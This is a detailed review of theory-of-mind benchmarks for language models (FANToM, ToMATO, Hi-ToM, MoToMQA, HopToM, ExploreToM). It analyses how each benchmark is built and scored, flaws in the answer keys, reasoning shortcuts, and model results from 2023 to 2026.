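FANToM's conversations still contain some clues about who is present, because speakers announce when they leave and return, with lines such as "Hey guys, I'll go grab a coffee." The model has to connect a speaker's absence with what that speaker missed, but it never has to notice an unannounced departure.

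### One missed fact, six kinds of question

In Kim and colleagues' example, Kailey leaves a conversation to get a coffee. While she is gone, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey comes back, so she doesn't know it, even though it appears in the conversation given to the model.

InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote the 256 conversations one subtopic at a time. It was told that the characters had just met at a social event. Each conversation starts with two or three people, and up to five can be present at once. Between subtopics, a script randomly picks someone to leave or join, and gives anyone leaving one of 64 reasons, such as an expiring parking meter. When a character returns, the instructions forbid any mention of details from the earlier conversation, because another character might otherwise tell Kailey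 what was said.

GPT-4 then identified information that came up only before a character joined. It used this to write factual questions, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", with two answers to each. The full answer, that Linda has a golden retriever, uses the part of the conversation that Kailey missed. The limited answer, that there is no information about the breed, uses only what was said while she was there. Kim and colleagues built the questions in these steps because models did badly when asked to write theory-of-mind questions directly from a conversation.

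Each fact leads to six types of question.

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know the breed |
| Belief, multiple choice | The same question with two options | She does not know the breed |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
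| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to this question? | Yes |
| Information access, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

All six depend on who knows the breed. The answerability questions also require the model to find the breed itself before deciding who knows it. The yes/no questions cover the characters one at a time, with an average of 3.8 per fact. In total there are about 10,000 questions on 703 facts.

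Sometimes the answer key assigns the absent person a specific belief about what she missed. In another conversation, Gina is away when Anna says she kept going at CrossFit by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat songs get her going when she works out. According to the key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. Gina could guess this, but "Gina doesn't know" seems at least as good an answer. The problem hardly matters in the multiple-choice version, where the only other option is the explanation Gina missed, but it matters more when the model answers in its own words.

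### Scoring and human checks

For free-response questions, the program SentenceBERT converts the model's response and the two reference answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. The response counts as correct if it is closer to the answer from Kailey's point of view than to the full answer. A string of names can pass this test by accident, so Kim and colleagues also report how many words the response shares with the correct answer.

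The other types are simpler to score. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong. A list is correct only if it includes everyone who knows and nobody else. The yes/no questions count towards the joint score only if the model is right about every character.

The strictest joint score covers all six question types. A second version leaves out free-response questions because the human participants did not answer them, and Kim and colleagues use this version to compare models with humans.

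The researchers made the wrong belief answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that picks the answer with the most familiar wording will fail. A model that always chose "does not know" would pass the multiple-choice question about Kailey but fail the list questions, because Linda, David and Sally do know the breed.

To check the dataset, Kim and colleagues hired 32 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers read each conversation. In ten cases, one of the three judged the conversation incoherent, and the researchers revised it. The workers also checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and the researchers removed the question sets that any worker marked as wrong, which were about 8.6% of the total.

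### Results in 2023

The main results use short excerpts, which contain only the part of the conversation where someone leaves and comes back. For the answerability and access columns in the table, a model must get both the list and all the yes/no answers right, while people answered only the lists. Flan-T5 XL is an open Google model that the researchers fine-tuned on some of FANToM's topics and tested on others.

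| Respondent | Belief, multiple choice | Answerability | Information access | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, June | 80.6% | 40.2% | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, October | 74.7% | 31.4% | 41.1% | 14.8% |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 53.7% |

The human score of 87.5% comes from 11 student volunteers, who answered 32 question sets between them and got 28 right. With so few sets, the true rate for such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%, which is still far above GPT-4's. Without chain-of-thought, the same named version of GPT-4 scored 12.3% in June and 4.1% in October, so a version name did not guarantee stable results. No other model without training on FANToM got above 6.2%.

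Some models did worse than guessing. InstructGPT, which had written the conversations, got only 17.7% of the two-option belief questions right. It answered the factual questions fairly well, so it had probably found the breed and then answered as if Kailey knew it too. On list questions, models more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. Chain-of-thought reduced the first kind of error but, for most models, increased the second. It may therefore have worked partly by making models less likely to say that any character knew the information.

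Scores fell when models read the full conversations, which average 24.5 turns, compared with 13.8 for the shorter input. GPT-4's joint score in June with chain-of-thought prompting dropped from 26.6% to 15.4%, and the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL's dropped from 53.7% to 47.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to models having to find the relevant passage first, which means that scores on full conversations partly measure search.

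Second-order questions were often easier than first-order ones. On free-response belief questions, 12 of 14 combinations of model and prompt did better on the second-order ones. GPT-4 in October, answering directly, got 63.0% of second-order questions right and 49.1% of first-order ones. One possible reason the extra mental state didn't make questions harder is that everyone who hears the breed normally knows that Kailey is away, so Linda is right about what Kailey knows. The answer to "What does Linda think Kailey believes about the breed?" is then the same as the answer about Kailey alone. This doesn't explain why the second-order questions were easier, but perhaps naming two people makes it more obvious that the question is about a belief.

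### Does a low joint score show illusory theory of mind?

Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory theory of mind" for a model that answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. In their tests, models did much better on multiple-choice belief questions than on list questions, although working out what Kailey believes requires knowing whether she heard the breed. Scores also fell sharply when a model had to answer every type of question correctly.

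Guessing explains part of the first pattern. A coin toss gets a two-option question right half the time, but tossing a coin for each person gets a list averaging 3.8 people completely right only about 7% of the time. In June, GPT-4 scored 73.3% on multiple choice and 37.8% on answerability lists without chain-of-thought. A gap in that direction is to be expected even if the model understood the scene equally well in both formats.

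The second pattern is partly arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n questions right is pⁿ. At 90% accuracy, five answers give 0.9⁵, or 59%. The people answered only three types of question, which would give 0.9³, or 73%. The models had to give more than five answers, because the yes/no types require a separate answer for each character. With between ten and eleven answers per fact, and 90% accuracy on each, the joint score would be about 33%.

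So a low joint score does not prove inconsistency, because it could come either from a model that makes scattered errors or from one whose answers follow a coherent but often wrong account of who heard what. In the second case the errors would cluster, with some sets entirely right and others mostly wrong. The component scores in the previous table allow a rough check.

| Respondent | Joint score if errors were unrelated | Actual joint score | Highest possible joint score |
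|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.0% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, June | 18.7% | 26.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, October | 9.6% | 14.8% | 31.4% |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 28.4% | 53.7% | 54.4% |

The first column of figures multiplies the three component scores. For GPT-4 in June, this gives 0.806 × 0.402 × 0.577 = 0.187. There are about two belief questions per fact, so this column is probably a little too high for the models. The last column gives the lowest component score, which no joint score can exceed. Errors clustered to some extent for people and for all the models. People came close to the highest possible joint score, and Flan-T5 XL almost reached it, because when it got the access questions right, it nearly always got the rest right too.

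Flan-T5 XL still contradicted itself within each kind of question. It got 78.7% of the answerability lists right, but got both the list and the matching yes/no answers right only 55.9% of the time. In the other 22.8% of cases, it listed the right people but gave a wrong yes/no answer about at least one character. The same subtraction gives 10.9% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought in June. These figures are minimums for self-contradiction, because a model can also give a wrong list and contradict it.

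Kim and colleagues also measured consistency directly, by checking whether a model's answerability and access answers agreed about each character. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought was consistent in 73.4% of cases in June and 66.9% in October. Llama-2 Chat was less consistent with chain-of-thought (24.3%) than when it answered directly (43.3%).

This measure has weaknesses too. A model that answered as if everybody knows everything would be perfectly consistent. Some conflicting answers may come from getting the dog's breed wrong rather than misjudging what Kailey knows, since the answerability questions require the model to work out the breed itself. There is also no human score to compare with, because people did not answer the yes/no questions. Even so, GPT-4 gave conflicting answers about a character in roughly 27–33% of cases, which is good evidence that it lacked a stable picture of who knew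 what. The drop from 80.6% on multiple choice to 26.6% on the joint score makes the problem look worse than this rate does.

### Newer scores

In 2025 a partly different team, Kim and colleagues, tested newer models on 64 of the short conversations. They also tried a method called thought-tracing, in which the model goes through the conversation step by step, writes four guesses about what a character is thinking, and gives more weight to guesses that fit what the character says or does next. The table shows how often each model answered every question in a set correctly.

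| Model | Method | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | Chain-of-thought | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | Thought-tracing and chain-of-thought | 54.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Built-in reasoning | 44.4% |
| OpenAI o1, high effort | Built-in reasoning | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Built-in reasoning | 37.9% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | Built-in reasoning | 1.9% |

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reprint these scores and suggest that training models to reason makes them steadier, which raises a joint score. The gap between GPT-4o's 11.1% and o1-preview's 44.4% fits that idea. But GPT-4o, which had no such training, reached 40.7% when told to think step by step, higher than R1 or o1 at high effort. The o3-mini result is also hard to reconcile with the idea, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge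 that they have no satisfactory explanation for the smaller reasoning models' poor scores.

*CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reports joint scores for all six question types. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 14.4% using chain-of-thought, with its built-in reasoning switched off. It reached 28.0% with a method that labels each remark with the people who heard it, has the model answer several times, and then settles disagreements between the answers. In June 2023, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought had scored 18.4% on the six-type measure. The studies used different samples of questions, but FANToM is clearly not easy for a fairly small open model from 2026 without extended reasoning.

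Other recent results look much better, but they measure accuracy per question. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported 72.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 61.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All 1,805 of their questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and they left out the list questions. Neither this study nor the one by Zheng and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026 at full effort, so these figures don't show how close the best systems now come to the human score of 87.5%.

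The labels that helped Qwen suggest that models have particular trouble keeping track of who is present. Yi and colleagues tested this in 2026 by having a model convert each conversation into a formal list of events. An ordinary program then worked out who had heard each remark, and the model answered from that record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average over belief, answerability and access questions rose from 40.5% with chain-of-thought to 79.3%. (Yi and colleagues print the human 87.5% beside such averages, but it is a joint score and therefore a harder standard.)

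Yi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like FANToM mainly test reading and record-keeping, and test reasoning about beliefs much less. Their method makes this conclusion hard to judge, because a record of who heard the breed almost answers the question of who knows it. The result does show how simple the required reasoning is once the record exists, since a model only has to infer that Kailey knows what she heard and not what others said while she was out.

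### What the transcripts leave out

In FANToM, the model reads a finished transcript and doesn't take part in the conversation. A participant would have to decide whether Kailey needed to hear about the dog when she came back, and how much to repeat for people who already knew. A participant would also have to realise without a prompt that what Kailey knows matters, whereas FANToM's questions make this explicit.

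Kim and colleagues also note that all the conversations are limited to small talk on set topics among people with no earlier knowledge of each other. This keeps the answer key simple. If Kailey were Linda's sister, she would probably know the breed already, even if she was getting coffee when it was mentioned. Among friends or colleagues, a reader would have to consider what each person had learned on other occasions, which the transcript might not contain.

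In FANToM, being present also counts as knowing what was said. In a real group, David might be looking at his phone when Linda mentions the golden retriever, or he might mishear her. Somebody might message Kailey while she is in the queue. A text could include such details, but FANToM creates gaps in knowledge only by having people leave and join. It therefore doesn't test whether a model would spot the many other ways one person comes to know less than another.

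### ToMATO: hidden thoughts as the answer key

Two people can misunderstand each other even if neither leaves the conversation. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) creates such misunderstandings by having two copies of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other in character. Each copy has a goal and a personality hidden from the other. Before every line, it writes down its character's thoughts, starting from a set phrase such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". The researchers delete these thoughts before passing the line on, so each copy receives only what the other character says.

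The deleted thoughts become the correct answers. If Alice thinks at one point that she is frustrated, the matching question is about how she feels at that point. The three wrong options are thoughts she had at other points in the same conversation, so all four sound like Alice, and the model has to work out which one fits the moment. The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, each at first and second order.

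The same method yields false beliefs about feelings and plans, which FANToM does not cover. For example, Bob may think Alice is relieved when her thoughts show she is frustrated. Shinoda and colleagues put such a case in a separate false-belief set only if GPT-4o mini and at least two of three human judges agreed that Bob had misread her. They used 160 situations, such as one person trying to persuade another, and ran each with five pairs of characters to vary the personalities. After human workers and GPT-4o mini checked the material, 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions remained.

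People got 87.3% of the questions right. The best of the nine models in the original study, Llama 3.1 70B, got 77.9%, and GPT-4o mini got 73.5%. Mistaken beliefs about intentions were especially difficult. GPT-4o mini got 80.1% of the first-order intention questions right, but only 47.4% when one character had misjudged what the other intended. People's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 78.1% on the same two sets.

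The circularity objection to BigToM applies here too, since a Llama model wrote both the conversations and the answers. Llama models got the two highest scores, but Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B was close behind with 75.4%, so the Llama models probably didn't gain a large advantage from this. A more serious problem is that Alice's thought may depend on a goal that isn't evident from what she says. Judging by the human score, readers can usually infer the thought anyway, though perhaps not in the 12.7% of cases they got wrong.

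In October 2026, Chung and colleagues tested newer models on 1,396 ToMATO questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 81.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 66.8%. GPT-4o mini scored 75.1%, close to its original result, so the selected questions were probably about as hard as the full set, and GPT-5.6 Luna was still somewhat below people. GPT-3.5's rise from 55.8% in the original study to 81.6% in this one is harder to explain, though a different version or setup may be responsible. Until someone finds the cause, GPT-3.5's surprising lead over GPT-5.6 Luna on BigToM and OpenToM in the same study also calls for caution.

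## Beliefs about beliefs: Hi-ToM and other higher-order tests

FANToM and ToMATO stop at second-order questions, but people sometimes go further. A character in the sitcom *Friends* says, "They don't know that we know they know we know." Hi-ToM, which quotes that line, was the first benchmark to test language models on third- and fourth-order beliefs. In June 2023, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much worse on it as the order rose. Seven months later, researchers at Google gave GPT-4 a different set of stories and concluded that it handled nested beliefs about as well as adults do. The two tests require a model to work out different things, which helps reconcile the results.

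### How Hi-ToM builds a story

A Hi-ToM story has five characters and one to three chapters, and each chapter is one round of a hiding game. The characters enter a room where an object lies in a container. One at a time, each character either moves the object or leaves it alone and then goes out, while those still in the room watch.

After the last exit, the characters may make claims publicly to everyone or privately to one listener. All the claims are deceptive, partly so that a model can't find every answer among the object's first and last locations. Half the stories have at least one chapter with such claims.

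The script also adds distractions, such as a character losing his watch or liking a red box that plays no part in the game. The average story has 26 lines and seven containers, compared with nine lines and two containers in ToMi. Each question offers 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 6.7% of the time.

The five questions for each story run from zeroth to fourth order, and each one adds a name to the front of the one before. The listeners also need some way to decide whether to believe a claim. In Hi-ToM, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, because that speaker may have seen more. The models get this rule with every story, in a list of assumptions:

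- Characters see everything that happens in a room until they leave it.
- A character can infer another's mental state only if the two have been in the same room or have talked.
- Everyone tends to lie, and lying does not change the speaker's own belief. Characters tend to trust someone who left after them, and everyone knows the order of exits.
- Two people talking privately know that nobody else can hear them, while everyone can hear a public claim.

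### Where is the pear?

In one of the one-chapter stories, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop, where a pear is in a red treasure chest. They leave in the order shown in the table. Aiden then publicly claims that the pear is in a blue drawer. (Emma also tells Isabella something about a radish, which has no bearing on the pear.)

| Character | Move before leaving | Where the pear is when the character leaves | Character's belief after Aiden's claim |
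|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | To the blue suitcase | Blue suitcase | Blue drawer |
| Charlotte | None | Blue suitcase | Blue drawer |
| Benjamin | None | Blue suitcase | Blue drawer |
| Aiden | To the blue crate | Blue crate | Blue crate |
| Isabella | Back to the red treasure chest | Red treasure chest | Red treasure chest |

The zeroth-order answer is the red treasure chest. The last column gives the first-order answers. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin left before Aiden, so they believe him. Isabella left after him and put the pear in the chest herself, so she doesn't.

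At second order, Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is in the blue crate, because she saw him put it there and knows that his claim may be a lie. There are two possible answers to the reverse question of where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. He and colleagues say that, in their design, speakers believe all their listeners trust them. Under that assumption, Aiden thinks Isabella has accepted his claim, so the answer is the blue drawer.

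But the list given to the models omits this assumption and includes one that everyone knows the order of exits. A model that follows the list should conclude that Aiden knows Isabella left after him and so doesn't expect her to believe him. When he last saw the pear, it was in the blue crate and she was there too, so the answer is the blue crate. Aiden is wrong about Isabella either way, since she thinks the pear is in the chest. The published pseudocode doesn't settle which answer is correct, because it looks up each character's beliefs in a dictionary without specifying how a claim changes the entries.

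Other questions about the same story have clear answers even at higher orders. Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is in the blue drawer, because everyone heard the claim and knows that Benjamin left before Aiden. Adding "Charlotte thinks" to the end makes the question fourth-order, but the answer stays the same for the same reason.

The answer key is also inconsistent more widely. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 600 Hi-ToM questions. The dataset contains each one twice, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once without. For 138 questions, the two copies have different "correct" answers. None of these are zeroth- or first-order, but 35 are second-order, 48 third-order and 55 fourth-order, out of 120 at each order. The conflicting assumptions about speakers might explain some of these cases, since they matter only from second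 order upwards, but they can't explain all of them, because only 45 of the 120 fourth-order questions belong to stories with claims.

A model that gives the same answer to both copies of a question must lose marks, because the answer key differs between the copies of some questions. On fourth-order questions, such a model can be right on both copies of 65 questions but on only one copy of the other 55, so its maximum score is 77%. Over all five orders, the maximum is 88.5%. Some of the fall in scores at higher orders therefore comes from the answer key and would affect even a perfect reasoner.

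### The exit-time shortcut

Suppose Aiden had said nothing. A simple rule would then answer every belief question about the pear.

Each character believes the pear is where it was when that character left. A second-order question asks where A thinks B thinks the pear is, and the answer is the pear's location at the earlier of their two exits. If B left first, A saw where the pear was at that moment and knows that B saw nothing afterwards. If A left first, A last saw the pear with B still in the room and has no reason to think it has moved since.

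The same reasoning extends to any number of names. To the outermost character, the story ends at the moment he or she leaves. Anyone still in the room at that moment has seen exactly as much as the outermost character has, and anyone who left earlier has seen less. So for k named characters:

nested belief = L(min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ))

The answer is the object's location when the first of the named characters left. One example is "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is?" Charlotte left before the other three, when the pear was in the blue suitcase, so the answer is the blue suitcase. All 24 orderings of the names give the same answer. A model can therefore find it by comparing exit times once, without working through four levels of belief.

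Fourth-order questions are in one way the easiest to answer with this rule. If the four names are different, as they are in the published examples, the question leaves out only one of the five characters. In four cases out of five, then, the first person to leave is named, and the answer is where the object was at the first exit. In the remaining case, the answer is where the object was at the second exit. A model could do well on these questions by reading only the start of the story.

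TimeToM, a prompting method from 2024, uses a similar reduction. According to *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it finds the periods that the characters share, then treats a higher-order question as a first-order question about those periods. In the paper's tests, TimeToM raised the fourth-order score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 71% with chain-of-thought to 81%, but slightly lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

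### What chapters and lies add

In stories with several chapters, characters can meet again in another room, so comparing their exits from one room may no longer be enough. The model then has to find the last time all the named characters were together with the object. This search is longer but still doesn't require the model to build one character's view inside another's. In three-chapter stories, GPT-4 did best when the answer was the first or last container mentioned, which suggests that it often lost track of what came in between.

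Claims do more to block the shortcut, because they change what characters believe after those characters have left. When a claim is private, only some characters know about the change. Suppose Isabella also tells Emma privately that the pear is in a green box. Emma left before Isabella, so she believes it, and Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is in the green box. Charlotte didn't hear this, so she thinks Emma still believes Aiden's claim that the pear is in the blue drawer. Exit times alone aren't enough to work out both what Isabella thinks Emma believes and what Charlotte thinks Emma believes.

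But a public claim can settle several levels of belief at once, as Aiden's does for Benjamin and Charlotte. You and colleagues measure how often this happens. They cut a question down to its first name, then its first two names, and so on, and find the event that settles each version. They call the number of different events the question's effective order.

In the pear story without Aiden's claim, for example, the effective order is three for the question of where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is. Isabella's own belief depends on her move to the chest, and her view of Aiden's belief depends on his move to the crate. Adding Benjamin makes the answer depend on Emma's earlier move to the suitcase, and adding Charlotte doesn't change it. If the names are reversed, running from Charlotte to Isabella, the answer depends on Emma's move however many names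 are included, so the effective order is one.

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, all from stories with claims, have an effective order of four, and 89 depend on only one or two events. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer also matches the answer to a shortened version or the object's actual final location, compared with 67% at second order. Some increase is unavoidable because a longer question has more shortened versions to match, but the overlap means that a model that stops partway through the names can often still be right.

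Effective order doesn't establish how much reasoning a respondent does, as You et al. acknowledge. The two questions about Isabella and Charlotte have effective orders of three and one, yet the exit-time rule gives the same answer, the blue suitcase, for both. The measure can show that a question is shallower than it looks, but a high value doesn't prove that the question is deep.

### Hi-ToM scores from 2023 to 2026

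He and colleagues tested four models in June 2023. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly over all five orders.

| Model | No claims, direct answer | No claims, chain-of-thought | Claims, direct answer | Claims, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| Claude Instant | 49.3% | 52.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 35.7% | 26.3% | 35.3% |
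| Guanaco 65B | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% |

GPT-4 averaged 59% on Hi-ToM. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its overall score by less than two points and didn't help on stories in which characters make claims. The Hi-ToM paper suggests that more reasoning steps give the model more chances to be misled by a lie, and that the error then carries through to the answer.

Hi-ToM also reports a joint score, which credits an answer only if the model got every lower-order question about the same story right. Joint scores fell from near perfect at zeroth order to near zero at fourth. As with FANToM, the scoring rule exaggerates the decline. If a model answered 80% of questions correctly at every order, with unrelated errors, its joint score would still drop from 80% at zeroth order to 33% at fourth. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy also fell sharply, though it stayed above 20% on fourth-order questions,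 about three times the guessing rate.

GPT-4's joint score was 32 points lower at first order and 11 points lower at fourth order in stories with four deceptive sentences than in stories with none. The drop was probably smaller at fourth order because the score was already low without deception. Story length may explain part of the loss. The published examples have two claims per chapter, so a story with four would need at least two chapters.

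He and colleagues checked 300 step-by-step responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for errors. The models often answered a simpler question than the one asked. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks a carrot is, one response named the green box because Jack last saw the carrot there. GPT-4 gave the same answer to the fourth-order and first-order questions for 60% of stories, but the correct answers to the two questions were the same for only 22%.

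In 2026, Lei and colleagues tested newer models on 400 of the questions, 80 from each order. These are the chain-of-thought scores by order.

| Model | Zeroth | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
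| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 76.0% |

The steep drop in accuracy at higher orders seen in 2023 has largely disappeared. GPT-5.4 answered nine more questions out of 80 correctly at fourth order than at second, though that difference could be chance. With a method that reconstructs each character's view in turn, it answered all 400 questions correctly. A perfect score is possible only if the sample never included both copies of a duplicated question whose listed answers conflict.

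In September 2026, You and colleagues got lower chain-of-thought scores on the whole benchmark: 80.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 79.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 70.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 3 Flash scored more than 20 points lower than it did in Lei and colleagues' study. Lei and colleagues left its built-in reasoning at the default high setting, while You and colleagues did not request extended reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap. The conflicting answers in the answer key may explain some of the rest.

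### MoToMQA: short stories about people

Winnie Street and colleagues at Google wrote the stories for their benchmark, MoToMQA, by hand. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* presents the benchmark, which follows the format of the Imposing Memory Task, a test for adults. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as rivalry at work, an affair or a surprise.

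Respondents judge 20 statements about each story as true or false. Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each order from two to six. The other ten are factual and contain two to six basic propositions, to match the mental-state statements in complexity. If a model fails on a fifth-order statement but correctly judges a factual statement with five propositions, sentence length is less likely to be the problem.

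Street and colleagues recruited 29,259 UK adults, each of whom judged one statement. They tested Google's Flan-PaLM in February 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Statements | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Order 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Order 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Order 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Order 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
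| All mental-state statements | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| All factual statements | 94% | 94% | 98% |

GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from the human score, though people did significantly better at order five. Three other models scored between 50% and 59% on the mental-state statements. One of them, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" every time.

The human scores reflect majority answers, not the performance of a typical adult. For each statement in each condition, Street and colleagues scored only the most common answer from about 52 people. If each person independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A human score of 90% is therefore compatible with many individual mistakes, and GPT-4 matched the majority's score, which is a higher standard than matching one person's.

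The paper also reports that GPT-4 scored higher than adults at order six, with 93% against 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each order has only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four slightly different ways, so the lead amounts to about one and a half statements.

### How both verdicts can hold

MoToMQA numbers its orders higher than Hi-ToM partly because it counts the respondent's own thought, so its order five should correspond to Hi-ToM's order four. Street and colleagues also count every mental-state verb, including verbs that are not nested inside one another. When You and colleagues counted only nested states, MoToMQA's orders two, three and four became one, two and three, and orders five and six both became three to four. MoToMQA's highest orders therefore reach about the same depth as Hi-ToM.

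The answer formats also make it easier to score well on MoToMQA. A random guess is right half the time on its true-or-false statements, but about one time in 15 on a Hi-ToM question. A standard correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), lowers GPT-4's score from 89% to 77% on MoToMQA and from 59% to 56% on Hi-ToM, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 21.

Much of the remaining gap may come from what the stories demand. MoToMQA's stories are short and describe familiar situations, while a Hi-ToM story is a long list of movements among arbitrary containers, with an artificial rule about whom to trust. You et al. also found that for 10 of 21 true MoToMQA statements with at least three nested states, the story states the nested mental state outright, so the reader doesn't have to infer it. Using a language model to label the events, they estimated that the sixth-order statements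 had an average effective order of only two.

GPT-4 could therefore judge statements about everyday stories as well as a majority of adults and still often lose track of the events in Hi-ToM's lists. Hi-ToM has no human scores, so its results show that GPT-4 made many errors on the task but not whether people would do better.

### Does order measure mentalizing?

On MoToMQA, scores don't fall steadily with each extra mental state. GPT-4 did better at order six than at order four, and people did better at order five than at four. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at order five and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler explanation is that orders four to six hardly differ in nesting, so the scores depend mainly on which 14 statements happened to be at each order. FANToM's second-order questions were also often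 easier than its first-order ones.

Sentence complexity probably doesn't fully explain the errors either, because both GPT-4 and people did significantly worse on mental-state statements than on factual ones of similar complexity. But the match is imperfect, since a factual statement can reach five propositions by joining them with "and", whereas a nested belief puts one clause inside another. Street and colleagues also compared the two kinds of statement only across all orders combined, so their comparison doesn't show whether the gap widens as the order rises.

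Memory mattered little for people taking MoToMQA. Those who could still see the story while answering scored 92% on mental-state statements, and those who could not scored 89%, which was not a significant difference. One would expect this with 200-word stories. The result is little evidence about the role of memory in Hi-ToM, whose stories can run to three chapters.

A better test of order would keep the story and the number of names the same and change only how many separate views the reader has to distinguish. HopToM, built by You and colleagues, does this with 100 scenarios, each written both as a story and as a dialogue. Its main questions run from first to fifth order, and each has an effective order equal to its number of names. The control questions have just as many names but can be answered from fewer events or through a simpler question. The plots include people who watch unseen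 or misunderstand what they see, which blocks the exit-time shortcut. In their tests, a program that stepped back through the characters' observations in time order was 40 points less accurate than one that searched for each level of belief separately.

Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories without being able to reread them. They got 42% of the fourth-order controls right but only 7% of the main fourth-order questions. Both kinds of question have four names and come from the same stories, so sentence length and memory for the plot don't easily explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues found something similar in 2023. People's scores on deeply nested questions dropped sharply once they could no longer answer from part of the chain. But the HopToM sample is small, and at third and fifth order people did no better on the controls than on the main questions. They also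 got only 58% of the main first-order questions right, so the stories were hard to follow even without nesting.

When answering directly, the four leading models that You and colleagues tested in September 2026 averaged 74% on the main first-order questions and 20% on the fourth-order ones. With extended reasoning, their fourth-order average rose to 61%. Models that reason at length can therefore correctly answer many questions for which the exit-time rule is not enough.

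Even on HopToM, though, the answer format can affect scores more than the order of belief does. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 34% of the questions about the written stories correctly in its own words and 92% when it could choose from seven options. That 58-point gap is larger than the 48 points it lost between first-order and fifth-order questions. The options may let a model rule out wrong answers, but none of the other three leading models gained more than ten points from them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six.

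## Searching for stories that models get wrong: ExploreToM

The scripts behind ToMi and Hi-ToM combine events at random, so whether a particular story is hard for a model is left to chance. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) search for hard stories instead. Their system, ExploreToM, builds a story a few events at a time, tests a chosen model on each unfinished version and gives priority to extending the versions that the model gets wrong.

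Random stories also rarely require theory of mind. When the researchers combined entrances, exits and object moves at random, all the characters knew the same things in most stories. Only 13–32% of the stories had even one "interesting" question, meaning one whose answer depends on which character it is about.

### Stories as programs

ExploreToM starts by having a language model propose a setting, including the characters, rooms, an object, some opaque containers and topics of conversation. An ordinary program then builds the plot from a fixed set of actions:

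- entering or leaving a room
- moving an object to another container or another room
- changing an object, for example by salting an apple
- telling one person, or everyone in the room, about such a change
- chatting about a topic, privately or publicly

Two modifiers can change who notices an event: someone may watch in secret, or be in the room but distracted. If Diane secretly sees Beth salt the apple, Diane knows about the salt, and Beth doesn't know that Diane knows. In Hi-ToM, comparing when people left the room often gives the answer, but it doesn't in a story like this.

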